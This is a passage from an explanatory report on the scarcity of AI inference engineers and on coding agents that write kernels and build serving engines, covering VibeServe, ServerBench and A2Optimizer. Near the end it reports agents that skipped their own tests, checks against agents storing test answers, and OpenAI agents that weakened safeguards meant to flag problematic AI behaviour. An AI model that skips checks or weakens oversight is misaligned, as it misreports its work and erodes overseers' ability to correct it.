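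The price also covered Eigen's software for speeding up open models, and nobody outside the deal knows how much of the money was for the people. In its announcement, Nebius described a "capacity-scarcity world", meaning one with too little computing capacity. When GPUs are hard to get, software that produces more tokens from each one becomes more valuable, and so do the people who write it.

Less than two weeks later, Nebius recruited the core engineering team of Clarifai, another company with inference software, and took over its patents, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Nebius didn't disclose the price. In February, the French AI developer Mistral had agreed to buy Koyeb, a platform for deploying models, and take on its 13 employees, according to ABI Research's *The Battle for AI Inference Stack Control*.

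Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with Groq in December 2025 is the largest deal and the hardest to interpret. Fortune's *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition* (2026) describes it as an "acqui-hire", a deal made mainly to get a company's staff, but Groq announced it as a non-exclusive license for its technology. Groq's founder, its president and other employees moved to Nvidia, while Groq continued as an independent company under a new chief executive. SpaceDaily reports that companies largely use such arrangements to avoid scrutiny from competition regulators. That would explain why Nvidia took the staff and a license instead of buying the company, but it would not explain why Nvidia wanted the staff.

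Large companies have long bought small ones for their employees. A commentator quoted by LeadDev argues that the sums are new but that "the numbers alone don't make it a different phenomenon". The deals show that a few buyers will pay large sums for a proven team, but they are weak evidence of how hard it is for an ordinary company to fill one post.

### Several specialties in one job

Practitioners most often say that inference engineers are scarce because the job combines fields that engineers usually learn separately. TWIML AI's *How to Engineer AI Inference Systems with Philip Kiely* (2026) lists GPU programming, applied research and large distributed systems. According to LinearB's *Inference engineering delivers production-grade AI at scale*, people who are very good at one layer often know little about the others. Both pieces draw on Kiely, but job advertisements independently support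 this. Runpod wants one person to find problems "from scheduling and memory management down to kernels and interconnect". DataRobot, which sells AI software to businesses, asks for at least ten years of engineering experience.

A large company can divide these skills among several specialists, as Anthropic does with its separate jobs for the engine and the fleet, but a company with only one post needs one person who has them all.

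But many operators don't need the full combination. Modelplane's guide argues that the work suits platform engineers, who already run a company's servers and internal software. They know how to balance load, for example, but have to learn to send each request to a machine that already has its prompt in the cache. When Upbound, the company behind Modelplane, ran its own models, it found that vLLM and scheduling worked and that most of the time went into encryption, user identity, timeouts, storage and monitoring. Upbound has a commercial reason to make this sound manageable, but its experience fits the pay data, where people who develop an engine have the highest salary.

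### Practice on large systems

Engineers can learn the basics cheaply. InferQuest's *Become an Inference or Training Engineer*, a free online course, starts with exercises that run on an ordinary processor or in free cloud notebooks, and its kernel exercises need only a modern NVIDIA GPU. An engineer can try most of the techniques in this report on a mid-sized model by renting eight H100s for ten hours, which costs $240 at $3 per GPU per hour.

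Experience with large systems is harder to get. One prefill group and one decode group in DeepSeek's layout would cost about $8,400 per day, by the earlier calculation, and real traffic is hard to buy. Someone who had run only benchmarks would probably never have seen anything like Zhipu's cache fault, which was rare even under heavy load. This explains fairly well why few people can diagnose faults at scale, but it doesn't explain a shortage of people who can deploy a model on one server.

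### Know-how inside a few companies

According to Kiely, most inference specialists in 2022 worked at AI laboratories or big technology companies such as Google and NVIDIA. Some of their knowledge is still private. For example, Anthropic built its inference engine in-house, so outsiders can't study the code that serves Claude.

But this cause was probably stronger in 2022 than it is now, because much more is public. The code of vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention is open, and DeepSeek has described its serving system in detail. Companies publish less about what went wrong and how they fixed it, which is what a new engineer would most need to learn. Anthropic's postmortem of its 2025 bugs is useful partly because such accounts are rare. Acquisitions may also move people who used to publish their methods into companies with less reason to do so.

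### Methods that change within months

The Complex Systems podcast episode *Inference engineering and the real-world deployment of LLMs, with Philip Kiely* describes a technical stack that changes every six months. TWIML AI reports that new research can reach a live service within hours. Kiely finished *Inference Engineering* in January 2026, five months before OpenAI announced the Jalapeño chip.

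Constant change takes up experienced engineers' time and makes some of what they know obsolete. It also makes it easier for newcomers to catch up, and Kiely writes that they "can become experts quickly". The fundamentals change much more slowly than the tools. Engines still use continuous batching and paged memory, which date from 2022 and 2023, and engineers calculate whether a model fits on a GPU the same way for every new chip. Rapid change may therefore help explain why hiring is hard this year, but it's a weak explanation for a permanent shortage.

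### Demand from open models

Kiely dates the change in demand to DeepSeek's release of V3 in December 2024 and R1 soon after, which Kiely thinks closed the gap between open and closed models. Companies can tune how an open model runs, which they can't do with a closed one. The Pixel Pioneers' article gives the example of Cursor, a code editor company that built its Composer 2.0 model on the open Kimi 2.5 and then did a lot of inference engineering to make it faster.

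This plausibly created jobs outside the big laboratories, but no vacancy data from before and after 2024 shows how many. Growth in open models is usually measured by the number on Hugging Face, now more than two million, but that is a poor measure of staffing because most companies that use open models can rent them from a provider. Kiely acknowledged on the Complex Systems podcast that open models make Baseten's business possible.

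### Books, courses and a smaller intake of students

People entering the field have much more help now than in 2022. Kiely's book is free online. The popular developer site roadmap.sh has added a step-by-step guide to becoming an inference engineer. InferQuest is meant to take an experienced software engineer six months to a year of part-time study. It automatically tests students' work by sending requests to their servers, timing their kernels and checking that projects such as vLLM have accepted their code.

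Some of this material is also marketing. In the podcast episode *Teach the primitives or watch your competitor define them*, Kiely, Baseten's head of AI education, describes teaching as a way to develop the market. This gives Baseten a reason to present inference engineering as something every serious company needs, though it doesn't make the book less accurate.

Free courses are multiplying, but fewer students are enrolling in computer science at US universities, according to reports in October 2026. This can't explain any shortage today. A smaller intake of undergraduates won't affect hiring at this level for years, because OpenAI and Runpod both ask for five years of experience, which a student who started in 2026 would typically reach around 2035. Inference also needs so few people that a much smaller class could still supply them. A fall in the number of graduate students could matter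 sooner, because vLLM came out of a university laboratory and so did Eigen's founders.

A loss of entry-level jobs would be a bigger problem. Courses can teach how paged memory works, but they can't provide five years of professional experience. If companies hire fewer beginners, fewer people will qualify for the jobs in the table above.

### ShadowMQ: one flaw in several engines

In November 2025, Oligo Security reported that several serving engines had the same dangerous flaw. This may be because too few people with the right expertise were checking the code.

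An engine runs as several programs, often on different machines, that send each other messages. Many engines use a library called ZeroMQ to carry the messages and Python's pickle format to encode them. A pickled message can include an instruction to call a function, which the receiving program carries out as it decodes the message. If the program accepts messages from anyone on the network, an attacker can send one that makes the server send them the model's weights or install other software.

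The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the flaw to Meta's software for running Llama models. Cyber Security News reports that after Meta fixed it, Oligo Security found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Sarathi-Serve, the research system that introduced chunked prefill, was also vulnerable. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* explains that developers had copied files from one project to another, sometimes line for line. SGLang's fix was still incomplete at the time of the report.

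This is mostly ordinary code reuse. Programmers in every field copy working code from open-source projects, and knowing that pickle is unsafe takes general security knowledge, not expertise in inference. A shortage of engineers also doesn't easily explain why NVIDIA, which can hire almost anyone, shipped the same pattern.

A shortage of experts may still have played some part. When only a few groups write engines, they borrow each other's code, and a reviewer who assumes another project has already checked a file may not look closely. The incomplete fix could also be the result of a team having too much to do. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing serving engines with similar software that has many more maintainers, and Oligo's report doesn't do that.

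Whatever the cause, a flaw in one engine can affect a large part of the industry. Expert Insights' *Several Top AI Frameworks Hit By Copy-and-Paste Vulnerability* lists xAI, LinkedIn, Cursor and the main cloud companies among SGLang's users. Oligo sells security products, so it benefits from attention to such flaws, but Meta's fix confirms that the original flaw was real.

### The case against a shortage

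Most companies that use AI don't need an inference engineer because they can pay a provider per token. Modelplane's guide and Kiely's book both recommend this for new products. But in an interview with Cockroach Labs (2026), Kiely argued that every company will soon need a dedicated inference team, which seems to conflict with that advice.

Companies that do run models can get much of the expertise by installing software. When Google's Vertex AI service adopted a gateway that routes requests according to what each server has cached, the share of prompt text it found in the cache rose from 35 to 70 percent. For one coding model, the time to first token fell by more than 35 percent. Google reported these figures for a product it sells, but any customer can turn on the same feature without knowing how to build it. Coding agents may further reduce the need for specialists.

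High pay may also fall if the AI boom fades. OpenAI pays similar amounts for work outside inference, which suggests that much of the high pay comes from the boom in AI as a whole.

These are good arguments against a general shortage, but they are weaker against a shortage of people who can modify an engine or diagnose a fault that raises no errors. Renting moves that work to the provider, which then has to find people with the same skills, and packaged software helps least when the bug is in the package itself. A shortage of these specialists is likely, though nobody has measured it.

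### Who would go without

Large laboratories would feel such a shortage least, because they can pay more, train people on the job and buy whole teams. Small providers are more exposed. In the calculation above, an engineer who made a fleet of 50 GPUs 10 percent more efficient would save $88,000 a year, far less than Runpod's lowest salary. A provider of that size would reasonably install an engine with its standard settings and hope that they suit its models, although Moonshot's tests of Kimi showed that the standard setup can be broken without anyone noticing.

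Public bodies face a similar problem if the law or their own rules require them to keep data on their own machines rather than send it to a shared service. Few could match a salary of $320,000. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built vLLM-Lens, so a public body can do advanced work of this kind if it makes that work a priority.

Safety researchers outside the AI laboratories need engine skills to study large models, because the values they want to read are hard to reach inside software built for speed. Anthropic tells applicants for its engine team that they will work closely with its safety teams. A researcher at a university or a small nonprofit usually has no engine specialist to work with. They can use a public tool such as vLLM-Lens, learn the engine's internals themselves, or study a smaller model in a slower library, in which case the results may not apply to the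 models people actually use.

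## Coding agents that do inference engineering

A shortage of people who can work on serving engines would matter less if software could do the work. Coding agents are language models that edit files, run programs and act on the results. They already write GPU kernels, tune engines and build small serving systems from scratch. They do this best when a program can score the result, but they still submit systems with faults that their own tests didn't catch.

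### A kernel contest without human-written code

At MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems, a University of Washington team won a category of a kernel-writing contest that drew 245 submissions. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that no human wrote or edited any of the kernel code. The winning kernels were for a kind of layer that replaces the growing KV cache with a summary of constant size. The team also came third with kernels for DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens.

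The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They first wrote a correct version in Triton, a language in which kernels are quick to write and change, and then translated it into CUDA. After that they ran NVIDIA's profiler to see where the time went, edited the code and measured again. In the contest's "full-agent" mode, which produced the winning entry, the agent also decided what to try next. In the "agent-assisted" mode, where the team came second, a person gave short directions such as "look at the bank-conflict counter". (A bank conflict occurs when several threads need the same section of a GPU's shared memory and have to take turns.)

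The result shows that agents can write competitive kernels, but it doesn't compare them with human experts, because the other teams used AI too. The two modes were separate categories, so placing first in one and second in the other doesn't mean that agents do better alone. Whoever gave the hint about bank conflicts also had to know what they are.

### Why a faster kernel may barely speed up a service

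Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which new kernels ran 1.6 to 6.6 times faster on their own but made the whole serving system at most 1.25 times faster. Amdahl's law explains how this can happen. Suppose a kernel takes up a share s of each pass, and a new version runs k times as fast. The rest of the pass takes as long as before, so the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Kernel's share of the pass | Kernel 1.6 times faster | Kernel 6.6 times faster | Kernel takes no time at all |
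|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.23 | 1.74 | 2.00 |

If a kernel takes a quarter of the pass, even a perfect replacement can't speed up the service by more than a third. The rest of the time goes to other kernels, communication between GPUs and the main processor, which schedules requests and launches kernels. For the same reason, large gains in small kernels from PyTorch's Helion, described earlier, raised vLLM's throughput by only about 5 percent.

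A kernel may also run more slowly in service than it did in the test. Lee and colleagues point out that kernel tests typically use a few artificial inputs, while in a live service the batch size, conversation length and load on each expert change from pass to pass. When traffic is heavy, a kernel tuned for small batches can be slower than the one it replaced. Some newer benchmarks help by taking their inputs from recorded serving traffic, but they still time each kernel by itself.

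### VibeServe builds whole engines

The Washington group has also had agents write complete serving systems. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that engines such as vLLM have to support so many models and chips that they miss savings available in particular cases. Writing a separate engine for each case used to cost more than it saved, but agents could make it worthwhile.

The user gives VibeServe the model, a slow but correct program that runs it, a script that checks accuracy, and a benchmark. One agent keeps a list of possible improvements and picks the next task. A second writes the code. A third runs the accuracy check and looks for cheating, such as storing answers to the test prompts. Once the code passes, a fourth agent measures its speed and suggests what to improve. VibeServe saves every accepted version, so the agents can return to an earlier one if a change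 turns out badly.

The group described six test cases in May 2026, and the current paper has seven.

| Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 | vLLM | About the same throughput |
| Qwen3.5 397B on four AMD chips | SGLang, adapted and tuned by the team | 2.33 times the goodput |
| Code editing with Qwen3 32B | vLLM with speculative decoding | 2.0 times as fast |
| Olmo-Hybrid 7B with a shared 32,000-token prompt | vLLM | 3.45 times the throughput |
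| Live speech recognition | A vLLM plug-in | First output 1.69 times as fast |
| JSON output on a MacBook | Ordinary decoding | 2.6 times as fast |
| Image generation on a MacBook | PyTorch | 6.27 times as fast |

Matching vLLM on Llama is arguably the most impressive result, because human engineers have spent years on that case. The agents took 60 rounds and 25 hours to do it.

Several of the larger gains depend on a weak comparison. For Olmo-Hybrid, vLLM couldn't reuse the cached prompt in this workload, so it processed all 32,000 tokens again for every request. In the code-editing test, the user sends the text they expect back, which is mostly the original program. The engine uses this text as a ready-made draft and checks it 16 tokens at a time. Kamahori and colleagues report that it ran 5.95 times as fast as plain vLLM, but vLLM with an ordinary draft model was already about three times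 as fast as plain vLLM. On the AMD chips, the lead over SGLang fell from 2.33 times to 1.37 when agents spent the same 105 hours improving SGLang. More of the original lead came from the amount of tuning than from starting with an empty repository.

Splitting the work among several agents made a large difference. The full system reached about 10,000 tokens per second on Llama. A single agent doing all the jobs reached 617 after 35 hours, and it repeatedly skipped its own accuracy and speed tests. Without a library of notes on serving techniques, throughput stopped at 1,100 tokens per second. Those notes come from research papers and the code of existing engines, so the agents relied heavily on what human engineers had already published.

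VibeServe has only run on single machines. Kamahori and colleagues also didn't measure how hard the generated code is to maintain, which matters a lot to a company that would have to fix it years later.

### How ServerBench scores a serving system

The Washington group chose its own test cases and baselines. *ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models the same three tasks. (This Zhong works at Carnegie Mellon and did not lead DistServe.) Each agent gets a model to serve, one or two NVIDIA L40 GPUs and a simple server that handles one request at a time. It has eight hours, without internet access, to turn this into a fast serving system, and must decide how many user sessions the system will serve at once.

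The workload comes from recorded coding-agent sessions. Zhong and colleagues replaced the text to protect privacy but preserved the requests' lengths, shared openings and dependency order. A session can't send its next request until the previous answer arrives, so a slow server also gets less work done.

The score is called "dollars per dollar":

value of the tokens in requests that met both latency targets / cost of the GPUs

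For the Qwen3.5 9B task, input is worth $0.1044 per million tokens and output $0.1855. A request with 100,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens is therefore worth about one cent, but only if the first token arrives within 4.1 seconds and later tokens average no more than 23.5 milliseconds each. The two GPUs cost $0.82 for the half-hour final test. A system that completes 350 such requests during the test scores about 4.5 if all are on time and 3.6 if a fifth are late. Running more sessions raises the score until the server slows so much that too many requests miss the targets.

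The score doesn't measure profit. It counts cached input at full price, whereas DeepSeek, for example, charged about a quarter of that in early 2025. It also leaves out the cost of the agent, which was around $100 per task for Claude Opus 5.5 and $13 for GPT 6.1 Sol.

After the eight hours, Zhong and colleagues rebuild the system on a fresh machine and run it on sessions the agent hasn't seen. They check that it processes whole prompts, produces answers of the right length and still behaves like the original model. An agent and human reviewers then search the code for forbidden shortcuts. The accuracy test is fairly coarse, with only 20 questions, and a system passes if it gets no more than two fewer right than a plain version of the same model.

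### What the eleven models built

Of the 33 combinations of model and task, 22 produced a system that passed these checks, and 13 beat the better of vLLM and SGLang.

| Agent's model | Gemma E4B, one GPU | Qwen3.5 9B, two GPUs | Qwen3.8 27B, two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Better of vLLM and SGLang* | *0.61* | *1.62* | *1.47* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.47 | 4.40 | 2.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.97 | 4.34 | 2.01 |
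| GPT 6 Astra | 1.75 | 3.18 | 1.48 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 1.59 | 2.84 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.62 |
| GPT 6 Sol | 0.55 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.93 | Failed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.87 | Failed | Failed |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.22 | Failed | Failed |
| GLM 5.3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Sonnet 5.5 achieved the best result relative to the baseline, with 4.87 times vLLM's score on Gemma. But vLLM and SGLang ran with fairly standard settings, while the agents had eight hours to adapt their systems to one workload. The table therefore doesn't show that an agent would beat an engineer who spent as long tuning vLLM, and the AMD result in *VibeServe* suggests the lead would be smaller.

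The strongest systems combined techniques from earlier sections, such as speculative decoding and moving caches to main memory, and chose a sensible load. Sonnet 5.5 kept the Gemma server at four sessions while it rebuilt the engine, then later raised it to 32. At 36 sessions, the server produced more tokens in total, but too many arrived late. The better agents also tested a complete system early. Runs that at least doubled the baseline score had a usable full test after a median of 0.9 hours, compared with almost three hours for runs that passed the checks but scored below the baseline.

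A badly chosen test could lead an agent to drop a good idea. On the Gemma task, Opus 5 tested n-gram drafting on random text, which contains little to copy. It saw no benefit and left the technique out. Opus 5.5 also saw no benefit at first, but it later tested 60 answers from the actual workload, found that each step yielded more than two accepted tokens, and added the technique. Zhong and colleagues then restarted Opus 5 twice from the same point. Only the copy that received measurements from real answers adopted n-gram drafting, and its server scored 13 to 31 percent higher than the other's.

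A lucky test could do just as much harm. In one run on the 27B task, Opus 5.5 chose a configuration that had scored 2.99 in a 15-minute trial. It scored 0.48 in the final test, because the share of token value that met the latency targets fell from 76 to 17 percent. The trial had happened to begin with lighter traffic than about 96 percent of the samples that Zhong and colleagues later generated. Generating those samples took less than eight seconds on an ordinary processor, so the agent could easily have checked whether the trial's traffic was typical. The 2.64 in the table comes from another run.

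### Faults that short tests missed

Some of the systems that failed had worked well in the agents' own tests. On the 9B task, Qwen3.8-Max changed the rule for admitting new requests so that answers in progress wouldn't slow down. It tested the change with a short prompt and a trial that completed 11 requests. But the new rule never admitted prompts within a certain range of lengths, even when the server was empty. In the final test, a 315,000-token prompt fell in that range, and the server stalled.

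In a trial on the 27B task, Kimi K3 encountered two errors, one in the arithmetic and one in the prefix cache. It fixed the arithmetic, restarted the engine and tested one long prompt, which worked. But the cache crashed only when the engine stored the same prompt opening a second time, which a single prompt after a restart can't trigger. The crash happened again in the final evaluation.

In 8 of the 11 failed cases, a related symptom had appeared before the agent submitted its system. Only 5 of the 33 submissions had a recorded check that the model stopped at the right point under heavy load or in long conversations.

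Opus 5.5 ran a better test on the Gemma server. After adding code to pause and resume requests, it shrank the cache so that the server would have to use this code constantly. The test exposed an older bug, in which the server read cache memory before anything had been written there and produced invalid output. With the small cache, the repaired version passed all three tests and the unrepaired version failed all three.

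Zhipu's corrupted caches and Anthropic's top-k bug were both hard to find because they appeared only under particular conditions. Agents that build a serving system in eight hours can introduce such faults much faster than a human team, and an operator who looks only at average speed won't notice them.

### Agents wait for benchmarks

*ServerBench* gave each agent eight hours. Lee and colleagues measured what took up the time in a 24-hour run in which agents tuned vLLM for the model GLM-5.3-Flash on eight H100s. Testing the speed of proposed changes occupied the server for 18.8 of the 24 hours.

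Each change needs a test at several levels of traffic, because it may help at one and hurt at another. Testing five levels took about 1.3 hours on average. Measurement took 26 minutes of that, while starting and warming up the engine and the test software took almost 45 minutes. Of the 17 changes the agents sent for testing in this run, eight didn't help enough and three failed to run properly. Those 11 used 11.3 hours of server time.

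The run could have eight changes in progress at once. In each of the eight slots, agents spent an average of 36 minutes writing code, 21 checking that it worked and 449 waiting. Amdahl's law applies here too, so the run would have been hardly any faster if the agents had written their code instantly. Adding more agents would only have lengthened the queue for the server.

### Replacing most benchmarks with a simulator

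A2Optimizer, the system that Lee and colleagues built, predicts the effect of most changes without using the GPUs. Its simulator has a table of kernel times, measured once on the real hardware for different batch sizes and conversation lengths, and a copy of vLLM's rules for choosing which requests to process. To simulate a workload, it applies those rules, looks up how long each kernel in each pass takes, and adds up the times.

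Suppose a pass needs 3 milliseconds for attention, 8 for the experts and 2 for communication. The simulator moves its clock forward by 13 milliseconds. If an agent writes a kernel that runs the experts in 6 milliseconds, it adds the new time to the table, and the same pass takes 11 milliseconds. If an agent changes the scheduling rules, another agent makes the same change in the simulator. A2Optimizer then compares the decisions of the real and simulated schedulers at every step before it relies on the result.

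A full test takes about four minutes on a processor core instead of 1.3 hours on eight GPUs. The simulator also shows where further work might help. If a kernel takes 20 percent of the pass's time and the hardware allows it to run at most twice as fast, improving it can save no more than 10 percent of that time. A2Optimizer measures accepted changes on the GPUs in groups, by default eight at a time, and uses the results to correct the simulator.

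Lee and colleagues compared A2Optimizer with agents that tested every change on the GPUs. They measured how long it took to match the best throughput those agents reached in 24 hours. A2Optimizer took 4.3 hours for GLM-5.3-Flash, compared with 12.8 for the other agents, and 5.2 hours for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared with 23.3. Across four models it was 1.1 to 15.1 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.9. The largest speedup is less impressive than it sounds, because the other agents had improved that model's throughput by only 5 percent, and A2Optimizer exceeded this just by choosing better starting settings. The smallest speedup was for GPT-OSS-120B, where A2Optimizer took 21.2 hours and the other agents took 23.8.

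After 24 hours, A2Optimizer's throughput was only 6 to 11 percent higher than that of the ordinary agents. Simulation therefore mainly saved time, which is valuable when competitive open models are released weeks apart.

The simulator's throughput predictions were off by 6 to 7 percent on average, yet A2Optimizer could accept a change for a predicted gain of just over 0.5 percent. Much of the error probably cancels out when the simulator compares two versions of the same system, and Lee and colleagues report only gains that they confirmed on GPUs. The simulator also can't predict delays on the main processor. In one run, 42 percent of the throughput improvement came from four changes that could be evaluated only on a GPU, most of which reduced such delays.

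The tuned systems scored within 0.23 percentage points of the originals on a school math test and a general knowledge test. Three of the four models were tuned for long coding sessions, but both tests use short prompts, so the tests could have missed the kind of fault that *ServerBench* found. The team's company, a2sys, has a commercial reason to advertise efficient serving because it uses A2Optimizer in the inference service it sells. The slower agents in the comparison were also the company's own version of the usual method.

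### OpenAI's lower success rate

OpenAI's experience with its own agents looks much less favorable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August 1 and October 18 the agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, compared with 79 percent for monitoring training runs. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it had no obvious reason to understate the lower figure.

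This is consistent with *ServerBench*, because the work is different. An agent in *ServerBench* builds a new system for one model on one or two GPUs, can measure its score as often as time allows, and can't break anything that anyone relies on. A change to OpenAI's serving code has to fit into a large existing system, run on several kinds of chip, and keep working for other teams and many users. Much of that is hard to express as a score. By comparison, monitoring a training run mostly means reading measurements and noticing when something looks wrong, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

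OpenAI counts only tasks completed without human intervention, while *ServerBench* gives credit for any system that passes its checks, even one that scores below vLLM. An agent that came second in its category at the MLSys contest needed someone to point it toward bank conflicts, so it would presumably have failed by OpenAI's measure.

OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices affect the success rate. Suppose agents complete 80 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the success rate is 45 percent. If they come to trust the agents and make four in five of the delegated tasks hard, it falls to 24 percent, although the agents are as good as before. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, but OpenAI warns that the tasks researchers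 assigned may have changed as well. The 25 percent is therefore an estimate for the inference work that people at OpenAI chose to delegate, and it doesn't measure what share of all inference engineering agents could do.

### Relieving the shortage or moving it

Agents could help small providers most, since their fleets are too small for the savings to cover an engineer's salary. An A2Optimizer run uses up to 16 GPUs for a day, which costs up to $768 at $2 per GPU per hour, plus the agents' fees. The smallest throughput gain that Lee and colleagues found over vLLM's recommended settings was 12 percent. On 50 GPUs, that would be worth about $290 a day, enough to cover the cost of the GPU time within three days. A provider that has already tuned its engine would gain less, but many small ones probably haven't.

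But someone still has to decide what the agents should aim for and whether they have achieved it. Kamahori and colleagues treat the user's accuracy script as the final test of correctness, so VibeServe can only be as reliable as that script. Whoever writes the script has to think of testing what happens when the same opening is stored twice, when prompts are of every length, and when the memory fills until requests have to pause. People usually learn to expect such faults by running large systems, which was already the hardest kind of experience to get.

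The agents also must not be able to change the tests. VibeServe's agents can't edit the accuracy checker, a sensible precaution given that the single agent skipped its own tests. The risk also exists outside research projects. EconoTimes also reports that, according to OpenAI, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

Custom engines could create more work of this kind. When thousands of companies run vLLM, one may find a bug and report it to the others. An engine that an agent wrote for a single company has no other users, and perhaps nobody there has read its code. If the engine's output gets worse without an error, the company will need another agent or a person who can learn an unfamiliar engine quickly. Having agents improve an existing engine avoids part of this problem. In *VibeServe*'s Olmo-Hybrid test, agents that started from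 vLLM took about half the time to match the performance of the engine written from scratch.

Agents may also get better at verifying serving systems. On the 9B task in *ServerBench*, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.16 and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 4.40. The idea of shrinking the cache to expose a hidden bug also came from Opus 5.5. If this improvement continues, a shortage of people who can verify these systems may not last long either. For now, agents seem likely to reduce demand for people who tune engines sooner than demand for people who can tell whether an engine works correctly.
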